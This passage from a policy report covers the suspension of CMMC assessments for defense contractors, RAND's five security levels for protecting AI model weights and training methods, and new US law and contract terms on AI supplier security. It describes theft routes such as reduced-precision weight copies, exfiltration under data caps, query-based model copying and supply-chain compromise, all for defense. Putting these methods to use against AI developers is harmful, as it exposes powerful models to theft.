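Giddens said that the approach could limit what companies keep after bidding, but that some physical copies, such as printed drawings on the shop floor, would still be necessary. Cutting machines also need to receive instructions derived from the drawings. An intruder who controls the shop's own computer could see whatever an employee sees after logging in, though copying drawings from a screen is much slower than downloading files, as the intruder in Australia did with 30 GB of data.

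A shared environment also gathers many companies' drawings in one place, which makes it a more attractive target and a breach more damaging. That risk is probably worth taking when the alternative is a firm that uses "admin" as its administrator password, but less so if the environment's operator is careless. A supplier with six large customers might also end up with six environments and six sets of passwords, unless the government ran a common environment or made the prime contractors accept each other's.

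Grants and loans are the other way to help, and they leave the requirements unchanged. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already offer grants that small manufacturers can spend on CMMC, and CSIS suggests federal loans over ten years. A provision proposed for the 2027 defense authorization act would create a $50 million grant program, according to Pillsbury (2026). That would cover the full cost for 84 firms at SBA's figure of $593,800 each, or about 490 assessments at the Pentagon's estimate for the assessment alone.

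### What prime contractors did

The suspension binds contracting officers but doesn't stop prime contractors from asking their suppliers for certificates. In a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, a company that carries out assessments, 23.3% of primes said they were relaxing the requirement for subcontractors and 39.5% were still deciding. The remaining 37% or so were apparently keeping it. Among subcontractors, 10.6% said their primes had paused the requirement, while 76.6% had heard nothing from them about the pause. The survey figures are from MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026).

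The survey was probably small. Its percentages are consistent with 64 companies, 43 of them answering as primes, with 10 primes relaxing, 17 undecided and 16 holding firm. In a sample that small, a few different answers would change the results noticeably. Redspin also has a reason to publicize continued demand, and companies that answer an assessor's survey may be keener on certification than most.

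Still, the result fits the primes' incentives. They remain responsible for the finished weapon, and a third-party certificate helps them show they were careful, while the supplier bears most of the cost. A prime that had spent two years pressing its suppliers to prepare also had little reason to stop for a review that was supposed to last 60 days.

Of the companies in the survey, 78.2% were continuing toward certification or already had it, and 21.9% had delayed it or slowed down considerably. About a fifth had paused spending on certification, but most reported no change in their spending on security technology. If the same is true of companies outside the survey, the pause may have saved companies money on assessments without making their networks much weaker in the short run. It would take longer to show whether companies that no longer expect an outside assessment let their security decline.

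### The task force's options

Davies originally expected the task force to finish by late September and hoped to publish its report soon afterward (Edwards, *Kirsten Davies*, 2026). In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps.

Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a blog post by a firm that sells compliance services, describes options that the task force discussed but the Pentagon had not adopted. Some would clarify the existing program, with more consistent guidance for assessors, better CUI marking and clearer explanations of which systems need protection. Others would take longer, such as giving companies credit for certificates under other security standards, changing the deadlines for fixing gaps, and moving to the third revision of NIST SP 800-171. The task force also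 discussed restarting Phase 2 in a narrower form.

The same blog post relays an earlier Federal News Network article about the Pentagon's internal summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from defense companies. Respondents frequently complained about software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty over what they had to protect. Some also cited the cost of outside assessments. The pause suspended those assessments but left most of the other burdens in place, which is awkward for the Pentagon.

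A narrower Phase 2 would make sense if the Pentagon could choose the right companies. It could require outside assessments first from companies that hold large collections of design data, and rely on shared environments and spot checks for those with only a few drawings. But it would need to know what data each company holds, and its offices have had trouble identifying even which contracts involve CUI.

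In November President Trump picked Davies as acting national cyber director, the White House's top cybersecurity post, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director* (2026). The Pentagon didn't say whether she would remain its chief information officer. If she leaves, her successor will have to decide whether to resume outside assessments.

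## What an AI program has to protect, and from whom

Pentagon officials wrote their security rules for contractors that hold drawings, test data and design files. A machinist has to read a drawing to make the part, but most people who work with an AI model never need to see its weights, because they can send the model text and get text back. Weights should therefore be easier to protect than weapons data. Training methods are harder to protect, because researchers have to understand them and some are short enough to explain in conversation.

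### What there is to steal

A stolen missile drawing is useful only to someone with the engineers, factory and time to build the missile, but a thief who steals an AI model's weights needs only two more things to run the model, according to RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights. The first is computing power, which at the time cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The second is the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which the thief might be able to work out from the weights.

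| Asset | Size | Who needs it | How fast it loses value | Is part of it useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a leading model | Terabytes | Many use the model, few need the file | Over a few years | A large part, yes; 1%, probably not |
| Training methods | A sentence to tens of thousands of lines of code | Everyone who applies them | Weeks to years | Yes, a single technique can help |
| Other code | Probably megabytes | Much of the technical staff | Months to years | Often |
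| Training data | Terabytes | Teams that prepare it or train on it | Slowly, if nobody else has it | Yes |
| Access to computing power | Not a file | Anyone who trains or runs models | At once, when the owner cuts it off | Yes |
| Weapons data | One drawing to hundreds of gigabytes | Every firm that makes or tests the part | Years to decades | Often |

RAND left code, data and computing power out of its study, so those three rows are mostly inference.

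Model weights are easier to steal than their size suggests. RAND warned that a thief doesn't need a full copy, because models still work decently with each weight reduced to 4 bits. A model that takes up a terabyte at 16 bits per weight would shrink to 250 GB, less than half of the 614 GB that hackers reportedly took from a Navy contractor in 2018. Many models also divide their work among specialized parts, so RAND thought that stealing perhaps a quarter of the weights might be enough to gain dangerous capabilities.

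Weights also lose value faster than weapon designs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on training methods, cites research finding that better methods alone halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $12.5 million two years later. F-35 data, by contrast, was worth stealing in about 2007 and again in 2016. Some of the danger from stolen weights lasts longer than their commercial value, though, because most people who would misuse a model couldn't train one even at the lower price. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it has no reason to guard its own copies.

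A stolen training method doesn't give the thief a model, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterward. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its further training. A rival that had obtained the technique before researchers published it could have used it on one model after another. The rival would still have needed chips, data and engineers, but better methods can partly make up for a shortage of these. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched leading American models on several tests with far less computing power, partly through better methods, though analysts put its spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

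Training data varies in sensitivity. Much of it comes from public websites or commercial sellers, so RAND considered it less under a developer's control. But an AI program might also train on a national laboratory's unpublished experimental results, which would be far more sensitive. Computing power needs protection too, because someone with a stolen login could use a data center to train a model, or to run one whose weights they had already stolen, until the owner noticed.

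### RAND's five security levels

RAND published an interim report in 2023 and the full version in 2024, after interviewing about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal model weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and armed break-ins. The experts rated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. RAND then generally assigned each defense to the security level for the weakest class of attacker that could carry out the attack it was meant to stop.

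| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures | Government standard RAND cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, software updates within about two weeks | None |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, outside penetration tests | None |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets people use weights without copying them, background checks | NIST SP 800-171, CMMC Level 3 |
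| 4 | Leading state hackers in their routine operations | Physical limits on outgoing data, no phones near the weights | FedRAMP High |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on an isolated network, eight independent layers of defense | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. By RAND's definition, level 4 should stop the kind of operation that a leading state can mount more than 100 times a year, and level 5 is for the kind it can mount only a handful of times a year. Eight of the 38 attacks were probably feasible only for state-level hackers, so a company that plans only for criminals may overlook them.

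The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about almost everything at the upper levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state that really wanted the weights. Those levels are therefore a reasoned compromise rather than tested designs.

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group working on a standard for that level. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of such a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They argue that AI data centers need their own standard that its maintainers can update and that reduces productivity as little as possible.

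### Using a model without holding the file

Level 3 bars everyone from opening the weights directly, including employees with permission to use them, and this is the measure that differs most from ordinary computer security. RAND suggests three ways to work under that rule. People can use approved software that accepts text and returns answers, or that allows further training without revealing the weights. They can run any code they like on a machine that caps its outgoing data. Or they can work freely in a room that has no network connection and that no storage device may enter or leave.

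RAND would let 100 people use the capped machine, 50 use the isolated room, and only 20 copy the weights. Some of its experts wanted to cut access to the low tens of people, while others thought such deep cuts unnecessary or unworkable.

The protection a cap gives depends heavily on the size of each quota and the number of accounts. RAND's example is a monthly quota of 1 GB for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need almost 21 years to take the 250 GB copy, but someone who controlled all 50 accounts could take it in five months. Together the quotas would allow 600 GB a year, far more than the total of 1% of the weights' size that RAND suggests elsewhere for such a machine. A program that copied the example would also need monitoring to detect 50 accounts using their full quota every month.

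At level 4, a physical limit, such as a cable that can carry only so much data, covers every connection. RAND suggests capping the total at about 5% of the weights' size per year. For the terabyte model that is 50 GB, so the 4-bit copy would take five years to send out. The experts disagreed about whether such limits would seriously harm legitimate work. They surely would for a popular chatbot, but a research program could probably work within them, since 50 GB is about nine billion words of plain text, enough to send a thousand researchers 25,000 words each every day for a year.

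Some researchers would have a harder time. RAND notes that much popular software for debugging models or studying their internals needs full access to the weights, which breaks the level 3 rule. University groups may well want to do this kind of work. They could do it in the isolated room, but they would have to travel there.

A thief can also copy some of a model's abilities without accessing the file, by asking the model many questions and training another model on the answers. RAND recommends watching for unusual volumes of queries and blocking suspicious queries, but considers such AI-specific defenses less reliable than other defenses.

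### Methods that people carry in their heads

In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worked with 20 experts to extend the five levels to training methods. They counted 44 ways to steal a method. Six were new, including drawing a researcher out in conversation, recruiting former employees, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts worried most about people. They rated several attacks, such as exploiting a former employee or an exposed password, as feasible even for amateurs.

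The main defense is to divide the information so that few people know all of it. At level 2, a company tells each team only what it needs to know. Level 3 adds formal compartments with code names and separate nondisclosure agreements. At level 4, employees face travel restrictions and have to report certain relationships, and companies bar AI coding assistants that run on someone else's computers. An assistant with access to the whole codebase can show a user material from a compartment the user isn't in. Level 5 rules out remote work on the most sensitive methods and may require staff to live on site.

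Experts with an intelligence background mostly considered the stricter physical measures essential against foreign states, while some from traditional cybersecurity doubted they were worthwhile. The doubters have a good case when it comes to most methods. A technique that competitors will find in six weeks doesn't justify two years of travel restrictions, and researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams. The stricter measures make more sense for the few methods likely to stay secret for years.

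An AI program spread across many organizations already has some natural compartments, because a university group doesn't automatically learn what the company's engineers know. But the agency funds the program partly so that these organizations will exchange results. Each exchange adds people who know the results and could talk or leave, and no one can revoke what they remember.

The defense rules offer little help here because the DFARS 7012 clause doesn't cover what people say aloud. This matters more for AI than for weapons, since someone can explain a useful training method in full over the phone.

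### How secure the companies are

AI companies' security levels are hard to establish. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, said the companies' level was "not publicly stated anywhere," then gave a personal estimate. The speaker also said that AI developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this was becoming less common. Any company that does so falls short of RAND's level 2.

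Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought many developers probably already had the level 1 and 2 measures for protecting methods, or would want them. They didn't inspect any company, so this is an informed guess.

They also describe level 3 as within the range of what "security-conscious" defense contractors already maintain, but the audits and fraud settlements suggest that many other contractors would fail it. Until an outsider checks, an AI company's claim to have reached a given level deserves about as much trust as a contractor's self-assessment did.

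### How the defense standard compares

RAND puts NIST SP 800-171 inside level 3, alongside its own measures. The two lists overlap a good deal:

| RAND measure | RAND level | In NIST SP 800-171? |
|---|---|---|
| Multifactor authentication | 1 | Yes, for most logins |
| Access limited to what each person needs | 1 | Yes |
| Logs of access | 1 | Yes |
| Prompt software updates | 1, faster at 2 and 3 | Yes, but without RAND's deadlines |
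| Control of visitors | 2 | Yes |
| Penetration tests by an outside firm | 2 | No |
| Background checks, with repeated screening of key staff | 3 | Partly: the company decides how to screen |
| Use of weights without direct access | 3 | No |
| Caps on how many people can copy the weights | 3 | No |
| Two independent layers of defense | 3 | No |
| Physical limits on outgoing data | 4 | No |
| Vetting of investors | 4 | No |

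The standard covers most of the routine work of running a secure office network. It lacks measures that rely on model weights being a huge file that almost nobody needs to read. The last row of the table has a counterpart in the rules for classified contracts, under which the government examines a company's foreign owners before clearing it.

CMMC Level 3 adds 24 requirements from NIST SP 800-172, the enhanced supplement, to defend against skilled state hackers. Before the Pentagon had finished that level, RAND expected it to be useful against "persistent nonstate actors" and assigned state attackers to levels 4 and 5. If RAND is right, the Pentagon's strictest rules for unclassified data are one or two steps too weak for the attackers they are supposed to stop. The supplement strengthens the network around a sensitive file, whatever the file contains, but doesn't cover how people use a model.

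A company that actually met all 110 requirements would probably be near RAND's level 2 for its office network, and one that also met the extra 24 would be somewhat above that. Both would be well short of level 3 for their weights. This is an inference from comparing the lists. RAND doesn't make the comparison, and it warns that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

### Vendors and partners

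A developer can guard its own network well and still lose data through another firm's. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites a Meta language model that leaked in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in 2024.

Other cases in RAND's collection show how far a supplier's weakness can spread. In 2022 a criminal group broke into Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, through one of Okta's vendors, and from there reached 366 companies. Hackers based in China used a login stolen from a subcontractor to enter the US Office of Personnel Management, in a breach that affected tens of millions of security clearance records. Thieves took the payment details of 110 million Target customers after getting in through the retailer's heating and cooling system.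 None of these suppliers was making anything secret, so a duty that passes to suppliers only with protected information would probably not have covered any of them, just as it would not have covered the maker of Lockheed Martin's login devices.

AI developers can also be attacked through the free software they build on, which strangers maintain. In December 2022, someone compromised a package that PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, depended on. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated this kind of attack highly feasible for every class of attacker.

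RAND's rules for suppliers grow stricter with each level. At level 2, the security team reviews every new vendor. At level 3, any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must be about as secure as the developer, and no outside service may have access to the weights. Level 4 forbids any third-party access.

A program with many performers would run into the level 4 rule almost immediately. If the company that trained a model sent the weights to a national laboratory and two universities, the weights would be only as secure as the copy held by the least careful of the four organizations. The alternative is to keep the weights in one place and let the other performers connect to them through the kind of restricted software that level 3 requires. Contractors have proposed something similar for weapons drawings, but a machine shop has to keep some copies. A model's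 users need only its answers, so shared access should work better for weights than for drawings.

### Attackers with AI help

RAND's levels assume that skilled attackers are scarce. Amateurs try the same crude attack on thousands of targets, professionals put moderate effort into promising ones, and only a few states can tailor an operation to a single organization. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to increasingly help attackers with few resources. Nevo, who worked on both RAND reports, has a reason to stress the threat when arguing for a national effort on AI security, but the prediction is plausible. RAND also warned that its ratings described attackers' abilities at the time and that some could change substantially.

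If Nevo is right, most small firms will lose the protection of not being worth a skilled hacker's time. A start-up that makes testing tools for an AI program, or a university group with a login to its models, could face attacks that used to be reserved for large companies.

Basic security would become more valuable against attackers with AI help, because many break-ins use old flaws. Hackers got into LastPass, a password manager, by exploiting software on an employee's personal computer that was missing a fix released more than two years earlier. The SamSam extortionists used flaws from 2010 to 2012 in attacks between 2015 and 2018. The helpdesk flaw at the Australian engineering firm was about a year old. An attacker using AI could look for such flaws at thousands of small firms at once, and could probably turn a newly published fix into a working attack sooner than before.

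Fast updates would then matter more. RAND's deadline for installing security updates on employees' devices is about two weeks at level 1, seven days at level 2, and two days for critical updates at level 3. A firm with one IT person will struggle to meet a two-day deadline every time. Large cloud providers update their own systems, which is one reason RAND thinks small and medium-sized organizations are probably better off relying on big, trusted platforms than on defenses they build themselves.

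Even installing every update doesn't protect against a flaw that nobody has reported yet. If AI makes such flaws easier to find, each of RAND's levels will stop fewer attackers than it was designed to. Defenders can also use AI to find their own flaws first, but they need people to run the tools and fix the flaws. RAND recommends independent layers of defense, so that one unknown flaw isn't enough to let an attacker in. At level 3, it asks for two layers and a security team of at least two dozen people, or 5% of the staff if that is more. A five-person start-up can't meet that requirement, so it shouldn't hold anything that needs level 3 protection.

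## Security terms for AI contractors in law and federal programs, 2025 to 2026

An AI company that works for the Pentagon already has to follow the same security rules as an aircraft maker that holds the same kinds of information. One National Law Review article calls AI contracting "a convergence of existing defense procurement rules." But these rules mostly protect the government's information. Weights that a company trained for its own customers normally aren't controlled unclassified information (CUI), so the company can sell the Pentagon access to a model without any duty under the DFARS 7012 clause to protect the weights.

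In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to write security rules covering AI contractors. A year later the Pentagon had apparently published none, though it had written other terms for AI suppliers, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House.

| Instrument | Who it binds | Who checks | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defense act | Organizations that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon | Undecided | Undecided |
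| Pentagon instruction on AI coding tools, September 2026 | Pentagon software teams and, through them, AI services | Pentagon officials, who can audit the services | Teams may not use a service without approval |
| "Unbiased AI" contract terms, October 2026 | Suppliers of language models and their subcontractors | Pentagon contracting officials | The supplier has 15 business days to respond, then faces contract remedies |
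| Proposed supply-chain rule, July 2026 | Contractors of all federal agencies | The contractors themselves | The contractor must report within 72 hours |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies, voluntarily | Outside auditors | No legal penalty |

### What Congress ordered

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, Congress's annual defense policy bill, became law on December 18, 2025, and contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI. Section 1513, which AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) reproduces in full, requires the Pentagon to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires. The Pentagon must then make contractors follow it, either by amending its procurement supplement or through "other similar action."

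The section covers any AI system the Pentagon acquires and the components used to develop and run it. Congress named source code, model weights, training data, details of development methods, and software for testing whether the system is trustworthy. Apart from computing power, these are the main things a thief would want from an AI developer. They are covered even if the company developed them with its own money, because the Pentagon's purchase triggers the duty.

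Congress didn't define "acquired." The Pentagon often buys access to a model that stays on someone else's servers, and a company could argue that this is a service, not an acquisition. The argument looks weak because the section also binds organizations that only host AI for the Pentagon, but the Pentagon will need to settle the point in its rules.

The section covers organizations with a "contract or other agreement," which is broader than the CMMC clause and would include a start-up with an "other transaction" agreement. It is less clear whether the section covers a university with a research grant, because a grant is an agreement but the Pentagon doesn't normally acquire AI systems through grants.

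The framework must deal with insider threats, counterfeit parts, tampering, and the theft or accidental exposure of systems and data. It must also cover data poisoning, in which an attacker slips false or malicious examples into a model's training data. NIST SP 800-171 does little against poisoning, because its purpose is to keep information confidential. Congress also wanted rules on continuous monitoring and incident reporting, as well as AI security training for the Pentagon's own workforce.

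### How strict the rules would be

Security must be proportionate to the harm that theft or tampering would cause, and priority goes to the most capable systems. For those systems, the strictest requirements must give protection "similar to" that of national security systems, a legal category that includes computers used for intelligence work, commanding military forces and storing classified information.

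The new top tier would go further than CMMC Level 3, the Pentagon's strictest rules for unclassified data. It would probably fall around levels 4 and 5 in RAND's scheme, depending on which national security systems the Pentagon copied. An AI developer might have to protect a commercial model almost as if it were classified, even though many customers use it every day.

Congress also told the Pentagon to build on existing standards, including CMMC, "to the maximum extent feasible." Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) describes this as an instruction to incorporate the framework into CMMC. The wording is looser, and the Pentagon could argue that parts of the framework don't fit. That argument would be reasonable for the top tier, which would need a new Level or a separate program.

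The Pentagon must also consider what its rules would cost and weigh any slowing of AI development against the security benefits. In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) contrast this requirement with a January 9 memo on AI strategy, in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." They expect the Pentagon to favor speed too when it writes the framework, and think Congress may have to be "dogged" in checking that officials take the risks seriously.

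They are probably right about the direction. A company can usually estimate how many weeks a security rule will delay it, but nobody can say how many thefts the rule will prevent. Officials never produced such an estimate for CMMC. If officials weigh a measured delay against an unmeasured benefit, they will tend to give the delay more weight, even if everyone involved is honest.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which promotes the use of AI in cyber defense and rejects a licensing regime for AI development, according to *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an opinion column in the Washington Examiner. Three days later he gave Hegseth 120 days to review procurement so that the Pentagon could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. Without licensing, contract terms are one of the few ways the government can impose security requirements on AI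 companies, but the people writing those terms are also under orders to buy faster.

### Companies without a Pentagon agreement

The Pentagon might hire a start-up to adapt a language model to read aircraft maintenance records. The start-up might license the model from a large developer, rent servers from a cloud company and pay a fourth firm to prepare the training data.

The developer's weights and the fourth firm's data are both components of a system that the Pentagon is acquiring, so section 1513 covers them. But the section binds only organizations that have their own agreement with the Pentagon to do such work, which in this example means the start-up. The start-up would be responsible for the security of weights that it may never have held, and it could influence that security only through its license from a much larger company.

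Congress didn't mention subcontractors. The Pentagon could still write a term that passes the duty on to them, since the framework must address supply chain risks and the CMMC rules already apply to subcontractors. Until it does, the duty covers only companies that contract directly with the Pentagon.

### Deadlines and delivery

Section 1513 required the Pentagon to give the congressional defense committees a status update 180 days after enactment, on June 16, 2026. It set no other fixed date, so neither the framework nor the contract rules had a deadline. The framework has to include its own timetable, but the timetable is due only when the framework is. Congress did set a deadline for CMMC, and the Pentagon still took years to put it into contracts.

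The June deadline for the update had passed by July, as another opinion column, the Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets*, pointed out. Neither the update nor the framework appears to have been public by December. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline, because Congress didn't require it to publish the update.

A companion provision gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a cybersecurity policy for its own AI systems and until August 31 to report on threats and defenses, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The report was supposed to describe current practices and gaps, compare them with industry frameworks, and recommend any new powers or money the Pentagon needed. Its findings would be an obvious basis for the contractor rules, since officials need to decide how to protect their own AI before they tell companies how to protect theirs.

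A third provision, section 1533, orders the Pentagon to develop a standard method for assessing the AI models it uses, including their security. The method is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon must assess its major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year and it isn't used solely for research, development or testing. Basumallik and colleagues object that these exclusions may leave out the Pentagon's most advanced AI, which could have only a few users. A model still in a research program would be exempt however capable it was.

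### What the CMMC suspension changes

The Pentagon suspended outside assessments and Level 3 of CMMC through its own memos, which can't cancel an act of Congress, so it still has to write the AI framework and put it into contracts. But Congress expected it to extend CMMC, which for now consists mostly of contractors assessing themselves. If the Pentagon added AI requirements to CMMC in its current form, AI developers would assess their own defenses against the most skilled hackers.

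The Pentagon attributed the suspension to the cost to small firms and a shortage of assessors, but those reasons barely apply to the largest AI developers. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and they can afford an inspection. Government assessors have already examined hundreds of contractors, so a few more wouldn't overwhelm them. The assessors would need new training, because they know how to check an office network against NIST SP 800-171 but would have to judge whether a company's staff can copy its model weights.

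The suspension matters more for the smaller companies that section 1513 covers, such as a start-up that adapts a model or a firm that hosts one. They are in much the same position as machine shops under CMMC. The Pentagon could assess the large developers itself and give small firms access to models on approved servers, which would leave much less to inspect.

Congress didn't attach a penalty to section 1513 either. Once the requirements are in a contract, a company that ignores them could lose the contract or face a fraud case. The law firm Freshfields expects AI suppliers to face cybersecurity settlements like those with defense contractors. That seems likely, and AI companies employ plenty of people who could recognize a false claim about security. Until the terms are in contracts, whistleblowers have nothing to report under this section.

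### Terms the Pentagon has already written

A Pentagon instruction on software has limited how the department's developers use AI since September 8, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers may not put non-public Pentagon information, including code, into a generative AI service unless the service is approved and runs on Pentagon systems. For proprietary software, the service must also comply with the Pentagon's guide to AI cybersecurity risks. Its supplier must guarantee in the contract that it won't share the government's data and prompts or use them to train public models or any others outside the department. The supplier must also let officials audit and monitor the service's use.

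These security terms provide for someone to check compliance. They protect what the government types into the model, but the published summary mentions no similar guarantee for the model's weights. Someone who stole the weights could copy the model without seeing any Pentagon prompts.

In October the Pentagon issued contract language to carry out the president's order against "woke" AI. Suppliers of language models may have to document how their systems handle factual accuracy and ideological neutrality. If the Pentagon sends written notice of an output that seems to break the rules, the supplier must respond within 15 business days. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*, the terms also cover subcontractors that help provide the AI, and contracting officers should treat the terms as material requirements. That gives the Pentagon a basis for acting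 against a supplier that won't fix a violation.

The White House budget office set the government-wide policy behind these terms on December 11, 2025, a week before section 1513 became law. The Pentagon took about ten months to turn that policy on AI bias into contract language that reaches subcontractors, but after a year it had not published a security framework. The comparison is a little unfair because requesting documents about neutrality is easier than designing defenses against foreign spies. Still, it suggests that the Pentagon can write terms for AI suppliers quickly when the White House wants them.

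### Civilian agencies

Section 1513 applies only to AI that the Pentagon acquires. It doesn't cover the Genesis Mission, a multi-organization AI research program at the Energy Department that Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. A company that took part in Genesis and also sold a model to the Pentagon would have to apply the new protections only to its Pentagon work.

Some older rules could still apply to Genesis partners, depending on their agreements and the information they hold. A partner with a procurement contract would have to meet the 15 basic safeguards, and one with access to classified information would be subject to the NISP. The DFARS 7012 clause wouldn't apply, so it wouldn't require partners holding sensitive unclassified data to meet NIST SP 800-171. A proposed government-wide rule on CUI would narrow this gap by extending protection duties to civilian agencies'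 contractors, but a rule for contractors wouldn't automatically cover a university working under a grant.

According to LexBlog (2026), a separate proposal from July 2026 would gather the government's scattered supply-chain bans into one part of the federal procurement rulebook. Some of the bans prohibit a company from using a product anywhere in its business, even if the product is unrelated to its government contract. Contractors would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they use banned products and report problems within 72 hours. The standard of inquiry and the reporting rules currently vary from ban to ban.

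Banning risky suppliers could matter to AI developers, who build on other people's software and models. Congress has already used the annual defense authorization acts to ban Chinese telecommunications equipment and, in the 2026 act, certain foreign AI products such as DeepSeek's. But such bans don't require a company to secure its own model weights.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding."

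An outside auditor could still find weaknesses that a company's own staff had missed or chosen not to report. How much this helps depends on who chooses the auditor and who sees the results. If companies choose and pay their own auditors, those auditors will have the same incentive to be lenient as CMMC's outside assessors. They will also have no government standard to measure against, and the companies won't risk losing a contract.

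### The fiscal 2027 act

By December 2026, Congress hadn't finished the next defense act, which could tighten or replace section 1513. The House passed its version on July 22, 219 to 206. It would create a program to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, including those that arise while the department is developing or buying a system, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The version that left committee in June also had a framework for approving and deploying AI models faster, as MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reported.

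The Senate committee's bill focused on expanding the department's use of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own (MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*). It would also have required the military services to follow the same process for approving the security of their computer systems. In July, a vote to begin debating the bill in the full Senate fell short, 50 to 46.

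Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks offered an amendment on "collaboration on adversarial threats and AI security risks." The Congressional Record lists it as ordered to lie on the table, meaning that it was available for a later vote. It begins by adopting the definition of "antitrust laws" from an earlier act on sharing cyber threat information. The senators presumably wanted to let AI companies warn one another about attacks without fear of antitrust suits. Such sharing would resemble the Pentagon's voluntary program for defense contractors.

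In October a bipartisan group of senators introduced a separate bill that would have the Pentagon write new reporting requirements for large AI contractors, along with voluntary guidance (Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The reports would at least give the Pentagon some information about how these suppliers operate. It was very slow to learn this about the makers of aircraft parts.

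The November elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the act's future as uncertain, with the two parties still divided over the size of the defense budget and military action against Iran. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were trying to add AI chip export limits to the final bill at the start of December. Such limits would not protect model weights from theft, but they would make it harder for a foreign thief to run them.

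Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027. Section 1513 is already law, so the Pentagon will still owe Congress the framework.

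## Classified AI work under the cleared contractor system

Pentagon staff already use commercial AI models on classified networks, but the companies developed those models as ordinary products. Some writers on AI want the government to secure the research itself, with clearances and guarded sites. The National Industrial Security Program (NISP) is the existing system for applying such measures to private companies.

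### Commercial models on classified networks

In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop ways of using AI in national security missions, according to Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. By February 2026 Anthropic's Claude was the only one of the four companies' chatbots available on classified networks, and it was available through other firms, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*. The main route was Palantir's Maven platform, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*.

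The Pentagon and Anthropic then disagreed over contract terms. Anthropic wanted to bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes." The Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven other companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX) to run their AI on its classified networks, which it labels Impact Levels 6 and 7, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

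Amazon and Microsoft have long worked with the military in classified environments, while Nvidia and Reflection are new to such work, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft presumably have facility clearances. A newcomer may not need one if a cleared company installs and runs its model.

### Using a model and training one

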